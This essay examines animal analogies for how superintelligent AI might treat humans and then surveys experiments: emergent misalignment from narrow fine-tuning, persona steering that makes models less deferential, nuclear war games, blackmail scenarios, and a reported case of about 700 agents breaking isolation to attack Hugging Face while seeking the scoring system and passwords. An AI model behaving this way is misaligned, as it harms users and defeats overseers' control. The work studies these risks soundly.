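AI may also be able to add to culture much faster than humans do. Each child has to learn everything from scratch, whereas developers can copy what one model has learned. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) adds that transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Evolution could not easily give humans bigger brains, because a much wider birth canal would interfere with walking, but a company can connect ten times as many chips. Progress wouldn't necessarily be ten million times as fast, since many experiments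 can't be sped up, but a difference in speed alone could still be very large in its effects. A society that fitted a century of research into a year would soon have weapons and medicines that its neighbours couldn't match.

The culture objection therefore changes the chimpanzee warning more than it refutes it. It makes a single brilliant machine seem less dangerous, but a large population of AI systems that share what they learn seem more dangerous.

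### Conitzer's ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had found a way to make humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understood them. Seven short fictional memoirs by these humans describe how it might have gone.

In one comparison, humans build bridges for ants and spear anteaters. When a disease strikes, the humans do not know what to do, because their work for the ants never led them to study disease. In another, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

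Other memoirs describe safeguards that fail in different ways. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection. Humans limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug. If the anthill is sacred and everything else is permitted, humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect it. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some of them off at nearly the speed of light.

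The weaker party can't foresee the stronger party's options, so it can't give sensible instructions about them. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares made a related point with chess. He is sure that he would lose to the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, but he doesn't know which piece would deliver checkmate. Conitzer's claim is stronger, since even a beginner at chess can see the whole board and knows every legal move.

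Conitzer concedes that the analogy is "very much broken" in some respects. Ants could never have brought about the situation it describes, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. He says he is interested only in what the resulting situation would look like, not in how it could arise. This defence is legitimate because those differences hardly affect whether a weaker mind can foresee a stronger one's options.

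A more relevant difference is that humans, unlike ants, can learn from explanations. Someone from 1517 could not have invented the air conditioner, but a patient teacher could probably explain it to them in an afternoon. If people could similarly follow an AI's explanations, they could still help make decisions. Conitzer doubts that people could follow them, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Yet physicists understand it well enough to build lasers, so a partial understanding may be enough for many decisions. Conitzer also suspects that many AI alignment researchers have in mind a more modest system that people could still partly understand.

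Most of these failures have little to do with aggression, or with indifference, since the humans are devoted to serving the ants. The exception is the anteater farm, which exists only because the humans enjoy the killing. In the other memoirs, the fungus would have killed just as many ants even if the humans had disliked violence.

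## Comparisons with animals used to reassure about AI

Humans leave some weaker animals alone, look after others and occasionally campaign for them. People who expect advanced AI to be safe, or hope to make it safe, argue from these examples. In each example, the stronger party has a different reason for not harming the weaker one, and the weaker party is safe only while that reason lasts.

| Comparison | Why the stronger party does little harm | When the protection fails |
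|---|---|---|
| Ants | People have little interest in them | The ants are in the way |
| Bees | They pollinate crops and make honey | Something else does the job more cheaply |
| Pets | Owners enjoy their company | The owner's tastes or circumstances change |
| Chimpanzees | Jane Goodall and others campaign for them | Most people care more about other things |
| Babies | Their mothers are attached to them | The attachment is missing or fades |

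### Ants

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks superintelligent AIs will mostly ignore people. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview, he said that beings take most interest in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. Politicians watch other politicians, and frogs watch other frogs. People are smarter than ants but don't kill them for that reason, and he added that the world's ants weigh about as much as its people. (A 2022 estimate puts them nearer a fifth of the weight, which is still a great many ants.)

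Humans have more in common with the animals that fared badly. Humans are large, breed slowly, and use land and electricity that an AI might want. Very different beings can also compete, as farmers and locusts do. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber himself expected AIs to have many different goals, "often at least partially conflicting with those of humans", and thought physical resources would help decide which kinds of AI multiplied. An AI that left much of those resources to bystanders would probably lose ground to other AIs.

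The Hindu's headline *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) is hard to reconcile with the comparison with ants. But even if AIs were interested in us, that wouldn't guarantee good treatment. Laboratory mice are among the animals that interest scientists most, and scientists experiment on them.

### Bees, pets and Jane Goodall

Bees seem safer than ants because people need them. In 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of three insecticides, largely to protect bees. But beekeepers look after honeybees and do little for most of the other 20,000 or so bee species. Even honeybee colonies were often killed with sulphur fumes by European beekeepers who wanted the honey, until hives with removable frames spread in the nineteenth century. The new hives made it easy to take the honey and keep the colony, though they didn't make keepers any fonder of bees.

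The idea that people might become something like pets is older than computers. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that man would become "to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man". Many dogs live longer and more comfortably than wolves, but their owners decide whether they breed and when they die. American shelters kill several hundred thousand unwanted dogs and cats a year. People who buy pugs adore them, but breeders have given the dogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

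In online debates about AI, optimists sometimes mention Jane Goodall, who spent decades studying chimpanzees and campaigning for them. They argue that if a human could devote her life to a less intelligent species, a superintelligent AI might do the same for humans. One sceptic answered that Goodall's intelligence probably didn't explain her devotion, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. Chimpanzees remain endangered because most people, including most clever people, care more about other things.

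A defender of the comparison replied that people must choose what to care about because their attention is limited, whereas a superintelligence would have room for more. But more attention does not necessarily bring more concern. A farmer with unlimited attention would notice more rats and still see them as pests. A better defence is that an AI, unlike Goodall, can be copied, so a developer who managed to train one with her concern for weaker beings could run a million copies of it.

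### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg's (2025) *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* reports that he proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he later told an audience in Toronto that a baby's control over its mother is a model of less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones.

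Hinton is describing maternal instincts as a goal for AI. He did not know how to achieve this technically, reports Shibu (2025) in *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'*. In September 2026 he said of current AI systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

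Hinton returned to the subject in Tenerife that October. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts the mother with a tiger cub that grows up and devours the family that raised it. He also questioned whether a protective drive could last in an AI that can change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

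An AI's care for people would be more likely to last if it were one of the AI's final goals and not just a habit, since agents have a reason to preserve their goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) aims to build care that lasts. It argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and describes a learned disposition to care that the network's own reward can no longer change.

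The comparison has other weaknesses. A baby's crying influences its mother, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) considers the worry that powerful AI could make people passive by spoiling them, and points out that carers often act against the immediate wishes of the people they care for. Overriding those wishes may be right when a two-year-old wants to play with a knife, but adults usually expect a say in their own lives.

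Maternal care can also make an animal more violent. Mother rats attack intruders much more readily while they are nursing, and a bear with cubs can be dangerous to hikers. An AI that felt a mother's protectiveness toward one country's people might be very dangerous to another's. Many parents who love their children have hit them in anger, so temper still matters even when affection is strong.

Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects to the dated view of motherhood behind the idea of a maternal instinct in AI, and prefers governance and accountability. Societies already rely on both maternal love and law to protect children, since most mothers love their babies and the law also forbids mothers to hurt them.

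### Domestication as a model of AI training

Some people expect AI to become aggressive because competition will favour aggressive systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how many descendants they leave, and their offspring inherit those differences. Companies build many models, keep the ones that do well and copy their features into later ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expected the most ruthless AIs to win.

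Boudry and Friederich reply that spaniels meet the same conditions. The result depends greatly on who does the selecting, which the conditions do not specify. Breeders have often killed dogs that bit people, or at least kept them from breeding, so gentle dogs left more puppies. The Russian fox experiment worked the same way.

An animal is usually defined as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only half qualify, because most choose their own mates. AI models currently qualify more fully, since developers decide which systems to build, release and copy. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

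Boudry and Friederich also think AI development differs from ordinary evolution in degree. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, where nature mostly makes small, random ones. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so the lineages of their models mix. Both differences make selection less blind, and Boudry and Friederich argue that blind selection is the kind that tends to produce selfishness.

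They identify several ways in which selection could still produce selfish or aggressive AI:

- **AI could "go feral".** If systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied from copy to copy, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would favour whatever helped them spread.
- **Somebody could set up such a contest on purpose.** The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce.
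- **Breeders could want aggression.** An army might select the AI that kills most effectively, much as some people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

Imperfect control can be enough to prevent the first of these. Suppose feral systems double in number every week and people then delete some of them. If people delete 60 per cent each week, the population shrinks by a fifth a week and soon dies out. If they delete only 40 per cent, it grows by a fifth a week, and one system becomes about 9,000 in 50 weeks. The survivors would tend to be those hardest to find, so deleting the same share would become harder over time.

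Boudry and Friederich doubt that commercial competition alone would breed selfish AI. Regulation and customers who cared about safety helped make flying and nuclear power safer despite competition. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But the people who choose an airline are the ones who would die in a crash. Competition has done much less to protect people who live near airports from noise, and some of the harm from AI could similarly fall on people who never chose to use it.

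A more serious difficulty is that breeders can select only for traits they notice. Darwin wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters". A fox can't work out what the experimenter wants and pretend to be tame, but an AI might. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. They answer that this can't explain how an AI becomes selfish, because it assumes the AI is selfish already.

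That answer counters the idea that deception gradually leads to selfishness, but an unselfish AI might also deceive. An AI that wanted only to cure a disease might hide its plans from developers who would otherwise retrain it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately set such instrumental motives aside and acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out every catastrophe involving deceptive AI.

Breeding animals for tameness lowers their reactive aggression, which is a response to provocation, but may leave their proactive aggression, which is planned, unchanged. Similarly, an AI could stay polite under any provocation and still plan to disable somebody in its way.

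### Whether a little kindness would be enough

If humans could survive with only a little kindness from AI, developers would not need to make AI devoted to them. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued about this online in 2023. Christiano used "kindness" to mean roughly the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker beings get what they want. He thought humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way, and saw no good reason to be confident that AI would spend less than a trillionth.

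Christiano objected to treating everyone's death as nearly certain, but he still gave a roughly 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people through rapid industrialisation and conflict.

Soares argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. It could use the energy stored in living things, and the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. It might also want to stop people from building a rival AI. These reasons don't establish what an AI with a little concern for people would do.

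Sunlight can be used to estimate how much an AI would have to give up to spare people. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If an AI controlled all of that output, a billionth of it would provide more than twice the sunlight the Earth gets now. A trillionth would provide only 0.2 per cent of the Earth's present sunlight, so the oceans would freeze, but it would still be nearly 20 times as much energy as humanity uses. Christiano likewise thought that people need not die if the AI's kindness was around a billionth, but was less sure about a trillionth.

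The same share would provide much less for people if the AI were confined to the Earth. A billionth of the world's land is about 15 hectares, the size of a small farm. A slightly kind AI might therefore be most dangerous early on, when it had enough power to push people aside but could not yet spare them by giving up only a tiny share of its resources.

Soares objected instead that there are many ways of caring about what others want and that most of them would go badly for people. An AI that simply granted wishes might let teenagers commit themselves permanently to foolish philosophies. It is even harder to say what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve. He suspected that humans who met a young alien civilisation would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it asked for.

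Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is less complicated. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate it, people should try something else, and they don't need a complete theory of what the creatures would want to do so. I find this convincing about murder, which nearly everybody can recognise as unwanted. I find it less convincing about slower changes, in which people agree to each step but end up with a result they would never have chosen. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view and began to take more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but change them to suit itself.

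Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how strongly human kindness suggests that other intelligent minds would be kind. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they are at least a little kind to weaker beings. Christiano took this as evidence that such kindness isn't extremely rare. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that may have produced it, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours. Christiano answered that a long list makes humans look less exceptional, because other minds would have accidents of their own and the effects of many separate accidents tend to average out.

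That reply is strongest for aliens that evolved as humans did. For AI, Christiano pointed out that developers train models to imitate people who are often kind and reward the models for appearing kind. But he also found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives mostly before people were clever enough to see when kindness put them at a disadvantage, whereas AI training continues as the system gets smarter. If kindness often lowers a model's score, enough training will remove it.

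### Species that humans care about and harm anyway

The obvious objection to relying on slight kindness is that humans have it and have still done enormous damage. Many species are in decline even though economists estimate that the world spends more than $100 billion a year on conserving nature, or about a thousandth of its income. Not all of that is for the animals' own sake, but it is around a thousand times the share that Christiano mentioned.

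One answer is that people often have to give up a lot to spare animals. Protecting forest elephants means giving up timber and farmland that poor people may badly need. A superintelligent AI with the resources of many stars could spare humanity by giving up a much smaller share of what it has.

This makes it more plausible that humanity would survive, but not that it would be free. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for people would presumably refuse to give up half. Some people in these debates therefore expect humanity to survive with a tiny share of what it might otherwise have had and no prospect of getting more.

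### Sharing values and respecting boundaries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, distinguishes sharing people's values from treating them well, though people often assume that an AI's safety depends on whether it shares human values. A perfectly consistent utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, shares a value with most people. But with enough power, it might kill everybody and use their atoms to make something that produced pleasure more efficiently than human bodies do.

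Carlsmith also imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main ambition is to own paperclips. They fill their garages with boxes of them. Their neighbours may think this is a ridiculous way to spend money, but they have no reason to fear the sect, because it hurts nobody.

The sect is safe partly because its members give other people's wishes some weight, which is a friendly attitude. They also respect boundaries, such as other people's bodies and property, which is closer to a disposition because it limits how they pursue any goal. A collector who disliked his neighbour could still refuse to break into the neighbour's house to steal paperclips. The distinction matters most when an AI cares only slightly about people, because a firm refusal to kill could protect them even when killing them would greatly further its goals.

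Respect for boundaries would not keep people in charge. In a later version of the story, the sect's members are so clever and hardworking that they lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and influence. Everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from murder.

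An agent can also respect boundaries but draw them in the wrong place. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory. Many people who would never steal a neighbour's garden see nothing wrong with clearing a forest full of monkeys, because they don't think the monkeys own it. An AI might likewise respect the property of other AIs but not that of humans.

Most people think it is right to cross a boundary to prevent serious harm, such as child abuse. Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. They agreed that Fridman would not slaughter the aliens to escape, though he might well want to change their society. An AI that took the suffering of chickens seriously might see humans much as Fridman would see the aliens. If it was gentle, it might close our factory farms without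 hurting any farmers.

Carlsmith's earlier essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) describes two people who approached wild animals gently. The filmmaker Craig Foster dived in a South African kelp forest every day until a wary octopus came to trust him and rode on his hand. Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears, spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

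Foster's gentleness protected the octopus because he was the stronger of the two. Treadwell was weaker than the bears, so his safety depended on their dispositions and his own gentleness could not protect him. Carlsmith still hopes that people will approach AI with curiosity and care, since some AIs may be fellow creatures, but he wants them to remember the danger Treadwell faced. He adds that AI will understand people much better than a bear can, and that its training may make it seem more human than it is.

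### How AI differs from the animals in these comparisons

Developers can try to make AI kind to humans, test the result and train it again, whereas nobody designed humans to be kind to chimpanzees. But a design mistake can affect every copy of a model. If each of a million people has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerously violent, about 10,000 of them will be, and the other 990,000 can restrain them. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of having a dangerous disposition and a company runs a million copies, probably none will be dangerous, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they all will be.

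Training on human writing gives AI detailed knowledge of what people like and fear. A friendly AI could use it to avoid hurting people by accident, and an unfriendly one could use it to manipulate them. Soares accepts that language models have some understanding of human values, but he doubts that a model's ability to predict what a caring person would say is much evidence that the model cares.

AI can also talk to people, which ants can't. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do a lot of useful work if people could explain what they wanted. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, less than a human cleaner would cost. Even a deal as simple as "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both ants and people. People and AI could easily make such deals.

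Being able to talk with an AI helps people most if the AI would rather avoid force. An AI that dislikes using force will ask people to move even when pushing them would be quicker, but an indifferent one will ask only when that takes less effort. A deal also does little to protect the weaker side if that side can't enforce it, as many peoples discovered after signing treaties with stronger ones.

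Grace expects people to remain useful to AI for some time, though perhaps not forever. Ants can still do things that humans can't, such as crawling into a cracked pipe, but AI may eventually do everything people do. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart and use the material to make better trading partners. If AI came to need nothing from people, it would have no reason to exploit them and no selfish reason to keep them alive. Their survival could then depend on small differences in how much it cared about them or how reluctant it was to use force.

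## Experiments on AI models and recorded incidents

Researchers can copy an AI model exactly, change the copy's disposition, and give both versions the same exams. If the copy is more hostile but scores as well as the original, a difference in intelligence can't explain the added hostility.

There are two main ways to change a model's disposition. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, often a few thousand. In steering, researchers alter the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it.

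### Narrow training that makes a model hostile

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this spread of harmful behavior beyond the training task "emergent misalignment".

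*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that two controls in the original experiment, training on secure code and training on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip security holes into a stranger's program.

Training a model on bad advice in one field can also lead it to give harmful advice in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated thousands of questions per field, with correct and incorrect answers, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on only incorrect advice about cars. When a user then asked it for ways to make money fast, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.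 Copies trained on correct advice showed no such change.

After the insecure-code training, further training on only about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. So few examples are unlikely to have changed the model's intelligence much.

Even a badly affected model is hostile only some of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports. The models answered 168 questions about other subjects, eight times each, and between 27 and 35 per cent of their answers were misaligned.

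Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a damaged model may give harmful answers by mistake. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 harmful datasets, which made 104 altered models. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and anti-human sentiment, and left out questions on the subject of the training. To check for damage, they also tracked capability with three exams on science, arithmetic and following instructions.

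Two other AI models graded the answers. If a model behaved badly in a share *r* of its answers before the training and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

For example, a rise in bad behaviour from 10 to 28 per cent is a shift of 0.2, because the increase of 18 points is a fifth of the 90 points between the starting rate and 100 per cent. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

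| Model | Anti-human shift | Exam score (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.46 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.25 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.24 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.07 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

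Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B became clearly more hostile to humans while doing slightly better in the exams. This is the most direct evidence in any species or machine that hostility can rise while measured ability stays about the same. Some caution is needed because the last column shows that all three also gave fewer coherent answers, so the training harmed them in a way that the exams did not detect.

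Gemma-4-31B is a cleaner case because its exam scores and coherence hardly changed. Its shift towards deception was 0.43, which would raise the deception rate of a model that initially deceived in half of the deception tests to about 71 per cent.

Bigger models were not consistently easier or harder to corrupt. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. The researchers trained each model once on each dataset, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

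### Whether hostility and aggression come apart

These experiments separate disposition from capability, but not aggression from unfriendliness. A model that recommends wiping out humanity gives no weight to human welfare and also endorses force. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts, so their score combines aggression and unfriendliness.

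Some evidence suggests that different bad tendencies can vary separately. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of altered models that had identical scores on a standard short test of misalignment. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours. They also cite a finding that insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice tends to make them recommend harmful things.

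Other researchers have found the tendencies hard to separate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a model's general hostility while keeping its narrow, trained habit of giving reckless financial advice. The target was to keep the habit within five points of its original strength, and the attempt missed that target by about 90 points. A model given harmless training kept its own habit under the same procedure.

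The paper's explanation is that recklessness with a client's money is part of the broader disposition. That seems plausible, since a person who didn't mind ruining clients probably wouldn't be kind in other ways either. But the measures of recklessness and hostility overlapped, which would make the two look harder to separate than they are.

### Adjusting a trait inside a model

Steering offers finer control. The usual method, called a persona vector, starts from a plain description of a trait such as "evil". As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers record the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

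*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

While the model writes, they add α*v* to its activity. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

Steering a model's personality too strongly can reduce its general ability. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, found that suppressing a trait after training could lower a model's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam. Steering during training did less damage. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also tests steered models on MMLU questions from 11 subjects and on 500 difficult reasoning questions, to check that changing a model's personality doesn't ruin its reasoning.

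Wang and colleagues found that they could similarly raise or lower misalignment in GPT-4o. They searched 2.1 million features of the model's internal activity for ones that had become more active after the bad training, and narrowed these down to ten that controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most powerful, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the copies that had received the bad training. The researchers limited the size of these adjustments so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

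Not every model's personality can be changed this easily. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compares two open models and finds that personality changes that are easy to make in one are hard to make in the other. The method needs examples of evil behaviour from the model, and the harder one to change couldn't produce them, so the researchers had no evil vector to test on it. Almost any combination of intelligence and temper may be possible in principle, but a model's training can make some combinations hard to produce.

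Steering a model toward one trait may also change others. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tests five vectors, each meant to change a different trait, such as autonomy, persistence or attitude to risk. All five mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52.

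Before steering, 78 per cent of the model's actions were questions to the user, and it never ran code. After steering increased its autonomy, questions fell to 5 per cent of its actions and running code rose to 48 per cent. A developer who wanted only a more persistent model might get one that seldom asks permission.

### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared models as companies released them, which is less artificial than studying deliberately corrupted ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

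On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numbers showing which were more extreme. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

If the game against itself counts as two appearances, each model appeared 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

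| Appearances in which the model reached each level | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game accidentally escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini reached it once, by deliberate choice. Claude made the gravest threats most often but never started an all-out war. Which model was the most aggressive therefore depends on the measure, as does whether chimpanzees or bonobos are more aggressive.

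With so few games, most of these differences could be due to chance. They are more believable because an earlier tournament, which Payne helped to run, found similar tendencies in older models. In nearly 32,000 decisions in prisoner's dilemmas, where each player can cooperate or betray, Gemini was ruthless, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this led to heavy losses.

The clearest result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its intelligence and internal settings were the same throughout. Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular stories, which may account for part of the change. Still, anyone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 the gentlest of the three models.

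No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices.

The game is a limited test of the claim about violence. Payne calls all three models leading ones but did not match them for capability, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven months older than the other two. A model may also treat a war game as fiction. The most important limit is that the opponents also had nuclear weapons, and behaviour towards an equal can be a poor guide to behaviour towards the defenceless, as the earlier numerical model with invented numbers showed.

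### Models that reason more and cooperate less

Fine-tuning can separate capability from disposition, but there is some evidence that the two are linked in the models that companies actually build.

Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Four players each decide whether to give their points to a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. If each player starts with 100 points, a player who gives gets only 50 back, while the other three get 50 each. Everyone ends up with 200 if all four give, and with 100 if nobody does.

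GPT-4o gave its points in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 when the researchers made it work through 15 steps of reasoning first. Both results come from the same model, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the conclusion was partly built into the steps.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with versions built to reason at length. They also had the models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split points with another who has no say.

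| Model family | Gave in the public goods game: ordinary → reasoning | Average share given in the dictator game: ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Reasoning made every model family less generous, which counts against the idea that capability and friendliness are uncorrelated. Claude's small drop in the public goods game suggests that training can largely prevent the effect. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

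The reasoning models were less generous, but not clearly more aggressive. In other games, a player could pay to punish somebody who had treated others badly. When the offender had wronged a third party, GPT-4o punished them in 98 per cent of trials and o1 in 59 per cent. Google's reasoning model also punished less, while results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws its help rather than attacking anyone. If paying to hurt somebody counts as aggression, more reasoning made OpenAI's model both less friendly and less aggressive, and these changes would have opposite effects on the danger it poses.

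### Safety in newer models

Newer, more capable models also behave better on some tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable successor to Claude Opus 4.6. In coding tests where the testers supplied the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6.

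In experiments by Anthropic, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

These improvements don't show that intelligence itself makes models gentler, because Anthropic trains its models to behave better as well as to be more capable. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves, so better behaviour doesn't guarantee less danger.

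Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals", but had seen that it was willing to misbehave to complete tasks. On this account, any danger from the model would come from what it does to finish a task.

### Weaker parties

The dictator game is one of the few tests here in which the other party is helpless, yet most models gave away between a quarter and a half of their points. Only points were at stake, so the models lost little by being generous.

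Li and Shirado also mixed o1 with GPT-4o in groups of four for ten rounds. o1, the stronger reasoner, did better in these groups because it kept its own points and took its share of what GPT-4o gave. GPT-4o responded by giving less. In groups with two of each model, the share of players who gave fell from about 58 per cent to below 50. Groups of only o1 earned 740 points on average, against 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o, so o1 was best off among weaker models it could exploit.

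Vulnerable users are another weaker party. Four of the 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used came from such people, including someone who thinks she is pregnant and has been abandoned. Before any training on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that lacked the usual safety training scored 7 per cent for misalignment, partly because it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. The model wasn't generally hostile, but its developers had trained it to answer every request, so it may have been too willing to please. More concern for the user's welfare would have helped, but it isn't clear that a better temper would have.

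### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examines why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

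An AI tool sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the system that would score their work, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
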